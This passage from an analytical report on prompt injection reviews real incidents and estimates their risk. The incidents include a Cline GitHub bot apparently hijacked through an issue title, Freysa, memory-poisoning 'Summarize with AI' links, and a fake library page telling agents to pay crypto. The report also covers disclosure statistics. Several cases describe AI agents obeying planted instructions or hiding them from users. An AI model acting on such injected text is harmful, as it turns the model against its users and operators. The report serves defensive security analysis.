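The second step has the weakest support, because Rizwan explains what an attacker could do through the bot but does not publish a record of Claude doing it. Before the altered release appeared, Khan wrote that the attacker's first step was unclear, though the bot was "the most obvious path". If the theft did go through the bot, it must have happened before Cline removed the bot. Together with the recovered issue, this makes prompt injection the likely entry point but does not prove it.

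Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point. The altered package contained no malware, and a day earlier the same account had tried to break into a test project that New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Cline had not agreed to be tested, so the attack on it still counts as real.

The harm was small but is easy to exaggerate. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads but refers to machines in its headline, although downloads can include repeats and automated builds. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is better evidence that the package ran on real computers.

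Rizwan says that nobody accessed user data and that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". The second claim understates the risk, since OpenClaw can run commands and read files, and the security company Expel tracks 102 CVEs for it. The incident qualifies as level 4 because an attacker took control of a release and put unwanted software on users' machines.

### Amazon Q and Nx

Two earlier attacks on developers also involved AI tools, but neither attacker got in through a prompt.

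In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions, which let the attacker change the public source code. An automated process then included the change in version 1.84.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) describes the code as designed to call Amazon's command-line AI tool, so the attack would have used AI only after the extension was compromised. A syntax error stopped the code, and AWS says no customer's environment changed.

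The attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software, did much more damage. The project had a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that an attacker put shell commands in a title, and the workflow ran them. The attacker used this to steal an npm token and publish malicious packages, which remained available for four hours on 26 August 2025. The packages searched developers' computers for secrets and posted what they found in public GitHub repositories. According to BeyondMachines, the security company Wiz counted over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files.

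The malware also tried to use AI tools already on the victims' computers. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* lists Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and reports that the malware used them to search for sensitive files. The malware was already running with the user's permissions and used the AI tools as search programs. This was prompt injection only in the loose sense that the user had not intended the instructions.

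At both Nx and Cline, a stranger could write a GitHub title that caused commands to run on a build server. At Nx, a shell interpreted the title directly, while at Cline a language model probably read it and ran the command itself. A catalog that lists both as "injection through a GitHub title" would wrongly attribute the losses at Nx to prompt injection, when an ordinary scripting mistake caused them.

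### A contest and a hijacked bot

Freysa was an AI agent in a game whose players paid to send it messages and tried to persuade it to release a prize. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the game's makers billed it as the "world's first adversarial agent game". The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* puts the prize at $47,316.05, built up from the fees of 195 players who made 482 attempts. The winner convinced Freysa that its function for paying out the prize also approved incoming money, then offered a $100 donation, which led Freysa to release the prize.

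The attacker used prompt injection to win real money from Freysa, but the organisers had invited the attack, so it belongs at level 1. One win in 482 attempts is also a poor estimate of how often injections succeed. Willison points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that players could inspect the prompt and source code, and that the price of a message rose to more than $400 by the end.

The abstract by Brodt and colleagues describes their 36 cases as a mixture of studies and "real-world incidents". But with Freysa reclassified as a contest, the set appears to contain no successful attack on a target that had not agreed to be attacked.

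The hijackings of the Remoteli.io Twitter bot are a clearer case of real exploitation, though older and more trivial. The bot's owner had not consented, and the bot's public replies showed that the injections worked repeatedly. The case therefore reaches level 5, with direct injection as the entry point.

### Attempts with no known victim

Ordinary companies have made the broadest documented attempt to inject instructions into other people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which used pre-filled links, as Reprompt did. The prompts asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Website owners could get ready-made code for these buttons,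 promoted as a way to get AI to cite their sites more often.

The companies included health and financial services firms and one security vendor. David Kasabji's view that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely is still defensible if "attackers" means criminals, but marketers have started using it.

Microsoft's evidence supports level 2. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, but doesn't report how many users' memories changed. It gives customers a query to find who clicked on such links, but doesn't report how many people did. Its examples of harm, such as a business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Thirty-one companies tried the same technique, but Microsoft doesn't show that it succeeded repeatedly, so the case does not reach level 5.

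Scammers have also attempted prompt injection. In the payment scam that Zscaler reported, hidden text on a website for a fake Python library told AI agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the scammer's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the fee of 0.0012 ether. Even a matching payment would not have shown that an AI agent had paid, because the page also asked human visitors to pay.

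Zscaler then tested 26 models in a sandbox, using an agent that could browse and make payments. Two Llama models and two Gemini models made the payment. The test is level 1 evidence that the page could work, and the live page is level 2 evidence, but even together they don't show that the attack had a real victim. Sewani's ten web pages are also level 2 evidence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, he argues that the exact amount and steps in the PayPal instruction show that its author meant it for immediate use, but this is evidence only of intent.

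| Incident | Role of prompt injection | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Remoteli.io (2022) | Entry point | 5, with trivial harm |
| Cline (2026) | Probable entry point | 4, with minor harm |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons (2026) | Entry point | 2 |
| Fake Python library (2026) | Intended entry point | 2 |
| Freysa (2024) | Entry point | 1, because the target consented |
| Amazon Q (2025) | Not the entry point; a later call to an AI tool failed | Doesn't qualify |
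| Nx (2025) | Not the entry point; malware later used AI tools | Doesn't qualify |

A limited search for cases from June to November 2026 found the fake library but no confirmed execution. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises more dramatic incidents from OWASP's third-quarter round-up. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a Claude agent published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. SC Media does not describe an outsider's injection in either case. In the third incident, self-spreading malware used coding assistants' configuration files to keep running, which does not require misleading a model.

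*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams demonstrated four different ways to break AI agents within ten days in July.

### Expel's 4.2% and CISA's list

In August 2026, Expel reviewed AI-related vulnerabilities and reported "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of them. It was tracking over 1,250 CVEs across 50 vendors. Expel's criteria for exploit evidence include published demonstrations and high scores under EPSS, a system that predicts the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. The 4.2% may therefore include flaws that attackers have not used, although Expel at one point calls these flaws "confirmed exploited". For CVE-2026-21852, the flaw that leaked API keys from Claude Code, the only sign of exploitation in Expel's table is a demonstration on GitHub.

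The percentage also depends on how many CVEs Expel listed for each tool. Its article covers ten tools and lists 33 CVEs, the top three for each of nine tools and the top six for Langflow, a program for building AI workflows. The ten tools have 770 CVEs, and 33 of 770 is 4.3%, which is close to Expel's figure. As a share of all 1,250, it would be 2.6%. If Expel had listed five CVEs for each of the nine tools and all had met its criteria, the share of the 770 would have been 6.6%.

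Few of the 33 have much to do with prompt injection. Expel calls prompt injection the most severe category for Claude, but two of the three Claude flaws it lists, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852, work without misleading the model. The Langflow flaws are mainly access control failures. In several, the server ran code or workflows without properly checking who sent the request. In another, any logged-in user could run someone else's workflow.

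CISA keeps a stricter list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Expel counts eleven AI-related entries on it up to 19 August 2026: six for Langflow, two for the model gateway LiteLLM, and one each for the security scanner Trivy and the machine-learning tools Ray and MLflow. Nine of the eleven are among Expel's 33, so CISA's standard would lower the share for the ten tools from 4.3% to about 1.2%.

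Expel describes those nine, and none is a prompt injection. Besides the Langflow flaws, they include an SQL injection and a command injection in LiteLLM and malicious code in Trivy. Expel doesn't describe the Ray and MLflow flaws. According to PromptRiskDB, the Amazon Q flaw was not on CISA's list either, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-8217* reports that CISA separately assessed it as not exploited. That assessment is reasonable for code that could not run, but a reader could miss that an attacker had shipped the code to real users.

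The list is weak evidence that attackers avoid prompt injection, because it covers only flaws with CVE numbers. Those numbers suit software that an administrator has to patch, such as a Langflow server, but not Cline's badly configured bot or a company's "Summarize with AI" button, which are the best evidence that prompt injection is used in practice.

### Why so few cases are confirmed

One possible reason is that few people have tried. Help Net Security reports that Google and Forcepoint searched the web and found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but such searches can't count attempts made by email. Attempts may be increasing, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for them.

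It may also be that most attempts fail. Twenty-two of the 26 models Zscaler tested did not pay, and the models Khodayari and colleagues tested ignored most of the instructions found on live websites. But those instructions were written for any agent that might read them. Khan wrote his for one bot whose prompt and permissions he could read, and Claude obeyed every time. Low success rates could therefore explain why crude web injections have no known victims, but they are a poor explanation for the lack of targeted attacks.

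Attackers may have easier options than prompt injection. The Amazon Q attacker used a poorly restricted token, and the Nx attacker used a shell command. An intruder can take control of an exposed Langflow server without manipulating a model. The person who attacked Cline did not target only AI tools, since the same account also tried to smuggle commands into the name of a code branch at New Relic. The known incidents support this explanation best, at least for attackers who want to run code. It is also the least reassuring explanation, because such attackers will use prompt injection wherever it becomes the easiest route.

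Some successful attacks may go unidentified because they leave too little evidence. Bargury could reconstruct the Cline attack because GitHub activity is public and an archive had kept the deleted issue, but he could not recover the attacker's script. Company mailboxes have no such public archive. The email used in EchoLeak also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so a victim of a similar attack might see an ordinary answer and have nothing to report.

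Companies may also know about attacks and keep quiet. Cline didn't answer Khan's report for 39 days. After he published it, the company told him that it had revoked all the tokens and found no unauthorised releases. It corrected the claim about the tokens only after the altered package appeared. If the attacker had never used the token, the public might have learned only of some odd build failures. But one company's slow response doesn't show how many others have hidden a compromise.

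### Evidence that would separate the explanations

We can't tell from a count of confirmed incidents which of these explanations is right. Five thefts in a year could come from ten attempts that succeed half the time or from 1,000 attempts that succeed once in 200. A few more attackers would quickly cause many more thefts in the first case, but mostly more failed attempts in the second.

A security team could watch for attacks by setting up a decoy agent with a mailbox, fake credentials and complete logging. If someone later used the credentials, the team would know that an injection had worked and could trace how.

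| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Few attempts | Decoys and mail filters receive hardly any injections |
| Low success | They receive many, but models rarely follow them |
| Easier alternatives | Investigators find that intruders at companies with exposed agents mostly used stolen passwords or unpatched software |
| Poor logging | Decoys record successful attacks of a kind that ordinary companies' logs would miss |
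| Private handling | Confidential reports to insurers or regulators greatly outnumber public ones |

Several explanations could be true at once, and the mix may differ by surface. Decoys would mostly attract people who attack at random. Someone who wants one company's merger plans has no reason to email a decoy, so evidence about targeted attacks would have to come from the companies themselves and the vendors that hold their assistants' logs. Microsoft could already do part of this for the "Summarize with AI" buttons by checking, with customers' permission, how many people who clicked one now have the name of the company that placed it in Copilot's memory.

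## From disclosure counts to estimates of risk

Decoys and vendors' logs could show how often attackers use each surface. Without such data, people mostly rank surfaces by counting published exploits. That count depends on how hard researchers looked as well as how many flaws exist, and it leaves out most of what determines harm. It helps to write disclosures and harm as two separate formulas.

### Two formulas

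For one surface over a given period:

expected disclosures = exploitable flaws × chance of discovery × chance of acceptance or independent release × chance of cataloguing

Each chance applies only to flaws that got through the previous step. The third covers both a vendor accepting a report and a researcher publishing without the vendor.

Only a small share of findings may lead to a published vulnerability or a confirmed exploit. Anthropic attributed 23,019 findings to Claude in Project Glasswing, a search for software vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced 126 of them, or one in 183, to published CVEs and only one to confirmed exploitation. Some findings may still be waiting for a fix and others may not be real flaws, so the ratio could change.

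Harm has different terms:

expected harm = exposure × attack attempts × success × loss

Exposure is the number of deployed assistants that read the surface. Attempts are the average number of attacks on each assistant in the period, success is the share of attempts that cause harm, and loss is the average harm from a successful attempt. The number of flaws affects risk only through the success rate, because more flaws give an attacker more ways to succeed.

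| Term | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable flaws | At least one wherever someone has shown a sound exploit | The total |
| Discovery | Who published, and when | Hours spent and failed attempts |
| Acceptance or release | Program rules and some disputed rejections | Rejected reports that nobody published |
| Cataloguing | Differences between catalogs | Flaws that no catalog lists |
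| Exposure | Very little by surface | How many assistants read it, and with what permissions |
| Attempts | Crawls of the public web, one review of links in email | Email text, private documents, calendars |
| Success | Laboratory trials | Results of targeted attacks on real users |
| Loss | A few incidents, such as the Cline compromise | Losses that victims hid or never noticed |

### Twelve disclosures against four

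Suppose the record has 12 disclosures for repositories and four for email. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Repositories | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable flaws | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of discovery | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of acceptance or release | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of cataloguing | 50% | 50% |
| Expected disclosures | 12 | 4 |

If email and repositories have the same number of flaws, the threefold difference in disclosures comes entirely from discovery. Researchers must then have spent three times as much effort on repositories, assuming the chance of discovery rises in proportion to effort. In practice the ratio would probably need to be higher, because later searches partly turn up flaws that someone has already found. For example, if one unit of effort finds 20% of the flaws and each further unit finds 20% of those left, four units find 59%. If email received one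 unit, the flaw counts are equal when repositories received slightly more than four. If repositories received more than that, email has more flaws.

Such ratios are plausible because a few people produce much of the record, and Rehberger, the most prolific of them, focused on coding agents in August 2025.

Even if the equal flaw counts led to equal success rates, a successful attack through a repository would do more damage, because a coding agent can run commands.

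| | Repositories | Email, same deployment | Email, wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Attempts per assistant per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success per attempt | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $250,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |

When repository and email assistants are equally common, prompt injection through repositories causes five times as much harm as injection through email. Email causes more harm once there are more than 50,000 email assistants, which is five times the number of repository assistants. With 20 times as many email assistants as repository assistants, email causes four times as much harm.

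This reversal would hold even if researchers had searched both surfaces equally hard. In that case, repositories would have three times as many flaws as email assistants. Tripling the success rate of attacks on repositories would raise the harm to $750,000, which is still less than the harm from widely deployed email assistants.

The ranking also depends on whether harm is measured per assistant or in total. The expected harm per assistant is $25 a year for repositories and $5 for email, so a company with one assistant of each kind should worry more about the coding agent. An insurer covering all 210,000 assistants should expect larger total losses from email.

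### Lessons from older vulnerability counts

Analysts made similar mistakes with ordinary software flaws long before prompt injection. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) criticized journalists, vendors and academics for using raw vulnerability counts to decide which of two products was safer. Christey and Martin, who both maintained vulnerability databases, described four kinds of bias that affect such counts.

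Selection bias affects which flaws are discovered, for example when a researcher examines only software in one programming language. It also affects which flaws are catalogued, because no database's staff can watch every source. Publication bias concerns how much of their work researchers release. Abstraction bias, a term Christey and Martin coined, arises when one database gives ten flaws a single identifier and another gives each its own. Measurement bias covers errors in analysing a flaw, including the tendency to assume the worst when scoring a vague report.

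Their examples closely resemble the prompt injection record. In August 2008, a single researcher using simple methods caused a spike in reports of symlink flaws, in which a program follows a planted shortcut to the wrong file. A prominent researcher of industrial control systems later stopped publishing details because those details gave his new business an advantage, so a drop in published flaws after that would not have meant that factories were safer.

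Later studies estimated how many catalogued flaws attackers ever use. Mell and Spring (2025) report in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* that CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities had 1,228 entries in December 2024, compared with about 260,000 CVEs. The list covers only flaws relevant to the US government or critical infrastructure, so they also built a model from past EPSS forecasts. The model multiplies the chances that a flaw had no observed exploitation in each 30-day window, then subtracts the product from one. For one flaw in a WordPress plugin, no single forecast was above 16%, but the combined chance of past exploitation was 70%.

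Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* instead counts the flaws for which security companies had seen any exploitation activity.

| Estimate | Share of CVEs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mell and Spring, CISA's list | 0.5% | Confirmed exploitation, within the list's scope |
| Mell and Spring, model, CVEs since March 2023 | 1.5% | Expected share with observed exploitation |
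| Mell and Spring, model, all CVEs | 14.6% | The same, with less accurate scores for older flaws |
| Cyentia | About 6% | Any observed activity, among 237,687 CVEs |
| Garrity, first half of 2026 | 1.4% | Newly known exploited flaws divided by newly published CVEs |

The highest figure is about 29 times the lowest. "Exploitation activity" in the EPSS data counts attempted attacks, whether or not they worked, so even this measure can overstate successful exploitation. Exploitation also usually affects few organisations. Cyentia reports that half of all exploited CVEs never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations.

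Changes over time are just as easy to misread. Garrity's ratio of exploited to published CVEs fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. But in the last six months of that period, newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. The ratio fell because published CVEs rose by 45%. He also finds that the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 closely matches a decision by three security companies to assign more CVE numbers to WordPress plugins.

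Adding severity scores doesn't make disclosure counts a reliable measure of risk. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013) found that neither the US National Vulnerability Database nor a public collection of exploit code was a reliable guide to attacks in the wild. Using CVSS severity scores alone to decide what to patch reduced expected risk by only 3%.

The comparison with ordinary software fails in several ways. According to Cyentia, 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old, which is possible because people keep old software installed. When Microsoft fixes Copilot on its own servers, no old copies remain, so attackers may have less use for a published exploit. However, a patch for an ordinary bug usually removes the bug, while many prompt injection fixes still let untrusted text reach the model.

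EPSS also relies on data from companies with large networks of sensors that watch for attacks on known flaws. Comparable sensors would probably miss more prompt injections, because an injected email can read like normal office correspondence. It would therefore be meaningless to apply the 6% figure to the 36 published cases and conclude that attackers have used about two of them.

### What one exploit proves and silence does not

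A reproduced exploit proves that a surface is reachable in that version of a product, but no observation can prove that the surface is safe. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, calls this an inherent asymmetry in computer security and argues that it makes claims about what security requires impossible to refute. For example, refuting the claim that an assistant must ignore calendar entries to be secure would take an assistant that reads them and is known to be secure, but nobody can prove that an assistant is secure.

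A lack of disclosures is some evidence that a product is safe if people have searched it for flaws. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product has an exploitable flaw in how it reads calendars. If researchers searched thoroughly enough that they would have found and published such a flaw 90% of the time, the lack of a disclosure lowers that chance to 9%. If they would have done so only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%. Public records rarely show how likely researchers were to find and publish a flaw.

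### When monitoring finds no attacks

The reasoning veterinary officials use to assess a country's claim that its cattle are free of an infection also works for attacks on assistants. Officials can't test every animal and no test is perfect, so they calculate how likely a clean result would be if the infection were present at a chosen low rate. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review these methods in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*.

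Let p be the share of assistants that attackers target in a month, and d the chance that monitoring detects an attack when there is one. A monitored assistant then produces a detection with probability p × d. The chance that n independent assistants produce none is

(1 − pd)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − pd) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

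When pd is small, ln(1 − pd) is close to −pd, so

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If the true rate were higher than this bound, monitoring would have found at least one attack more than 95% of the time. With perfect detection, the bound is 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

Suppose a company monitors 2,000 assistants for a month with a detector that catches 30% of attacks, and it finds none. The upper bound on the share of assistants attacked is 3 / (2,000 × 0.3), or 0.5%. If the 2,000 are typical of a fleet of 100,000, attackers could still have targeted up to 500 assistants that month.

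This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The cases are independent. If the 2,000 assistants belong to four companies and attackers choose whole companies, the sample is closer to four. The bound is then above 100%, so the result is useless.
- The company knows its detection rate. It can estimate this by sending harmless test injections, but real attackers may hide theirs better, as Aim Labs did with the EchoLeak email. If the true detection rate is 3%, the bound is 5%.
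- Staff investigate every alarm properly. A real attack that they dismiss as a false alarm would turn into a false zero.
- The monitored assistants resemble the others, and the conclusion applies only to that month.

An upper bound on risk can be valid and still too high to be reassuring. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial covering 3,000 patient-years with no liver failure. The rule of three puts the upper bound at one case per 1,000 patient-years. If the normal rate is one per 100,000 patient-years, the trial can't rule out that the drug makes liver failure almost 100 times as common. Similarly, an upper bound of 0.5% a month is not very reassuring if one successful attack could expose every customer's records.

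### Uses that the counts can support

Published exploits are a good basis for choosing which surfaces to test. A team testing an assistant should include every surface the assistant reads that has a sound published exploit, whether there is one published case or eight. The team should also test some surfaces with no published exploits, because otherwise its results will have the same gaps as the record.

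The team should decide how much to test each surface by its risk, not its disclosure count. Veterinary programs often use risk-based sampling, which Meletis and colleagues describe as testing more where infection is more likely. For an assistant, that would mean testing more on surfaces that strangers can easily write to. The team could also test more where the assistant can do more damage.

The formula for the bound also gives a minimum number of attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing an injection that works 2% of the time, the team needs about 3 / 0.02, or 150 attempts. If its scoring catches only half of the successes, it needs 300. These figures apply only to attacks like the ones it sends. Real attackers change their wording after a failure, so a test with no successes is weaker evidence of safety than a survey that finds no infection in a cattle herd. The team should also record its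 failures and hours, because they measure search effort, which public disclosures leave out.

Someone who has to rank surfaces can report how the ranking changes under different weights. The table below shows this for the invented repository and email figures, on the assumption that discovery is proportional to effort and success to the number of flaws. Each cell is the harm from repositories divided by the harm from email, so a value above 1 ranks repositories first.

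| Effort on repositories compared with email | Equal deployment | 5 times as many email assistants | 20 times as many email assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 times | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 times | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Repositories rank first in four of the table's cells, email ranks first in four, and one is a tie. But a vendor that knows its own deployment needs only the column that matches it. Repositories rank first at every level of effort shown when deployment is equal, and email does when there are 20 times as many email assistants. In either case, the vendor can rank the surfaces without knowing how hard researchers searched.

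Telemetry can replace some of the guesses. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on about eight pages per million, and in their trials, models summarising plain text followed 3.9% of the instructions. Multiplying the two rates gives about one followed instruction per 3.2 million pages. An assistant that reads 1,000 random pages a day would follow about one injected instruction every nine years, but 10,000 such assistants would together follow about three a day.

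This estimate is rough because assistants don't visit pages at random, and the trials sampled different instructions without weighting them by how often they appear. It also leaves out how much damage each instruction would do. Published exploits help in judging that damage because they show which products could send out stolen data or take actions that could cost money.

### Whether biased counts beat guesses

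A security team still has to divide its budget, and biased counts may seem better than nothing. Even critics of vulnerability statistics partly accept this argument. *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), jericho.blog's post about the 2013 talk, calls the data sources primitive but "all we have right now".

In the invented example, a team that follows the counts of 12 and four spends 75% of its budget on repositories and 25% on email, while a team with no information splits the money evenly. If email assistants are widely deployed, email causes 80% of the expected harm, and following the counts is worse than splitting evenly because it puts less money into email. If deployment is equal, repositories cause 83% of the harm and following the counts works better. A team can't tell from the counts alone which case it is in, but it can often tell from a list of its own assistants and their permissions,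 which is easy to compile.

Drug regulators have similar data and limit how companies use it. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, much as researchers choose which exploits to publish. Hammad and colleagues note that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to say how common a side effect is. The guidance recommends the rule of three instead, but Hammad and colleagues warn that this rule can make a side effect not seen in trials look more common than it is.

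Counts are more useful for comparing surfaces when the search effort is known. Suppose one team spends 100 hours on each surface and finds nine working attacks through repositories and three through email. This is fairly weak evidence that repositories were easier to exploit in those products, because if both surfaces were equally easy to exploit, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.
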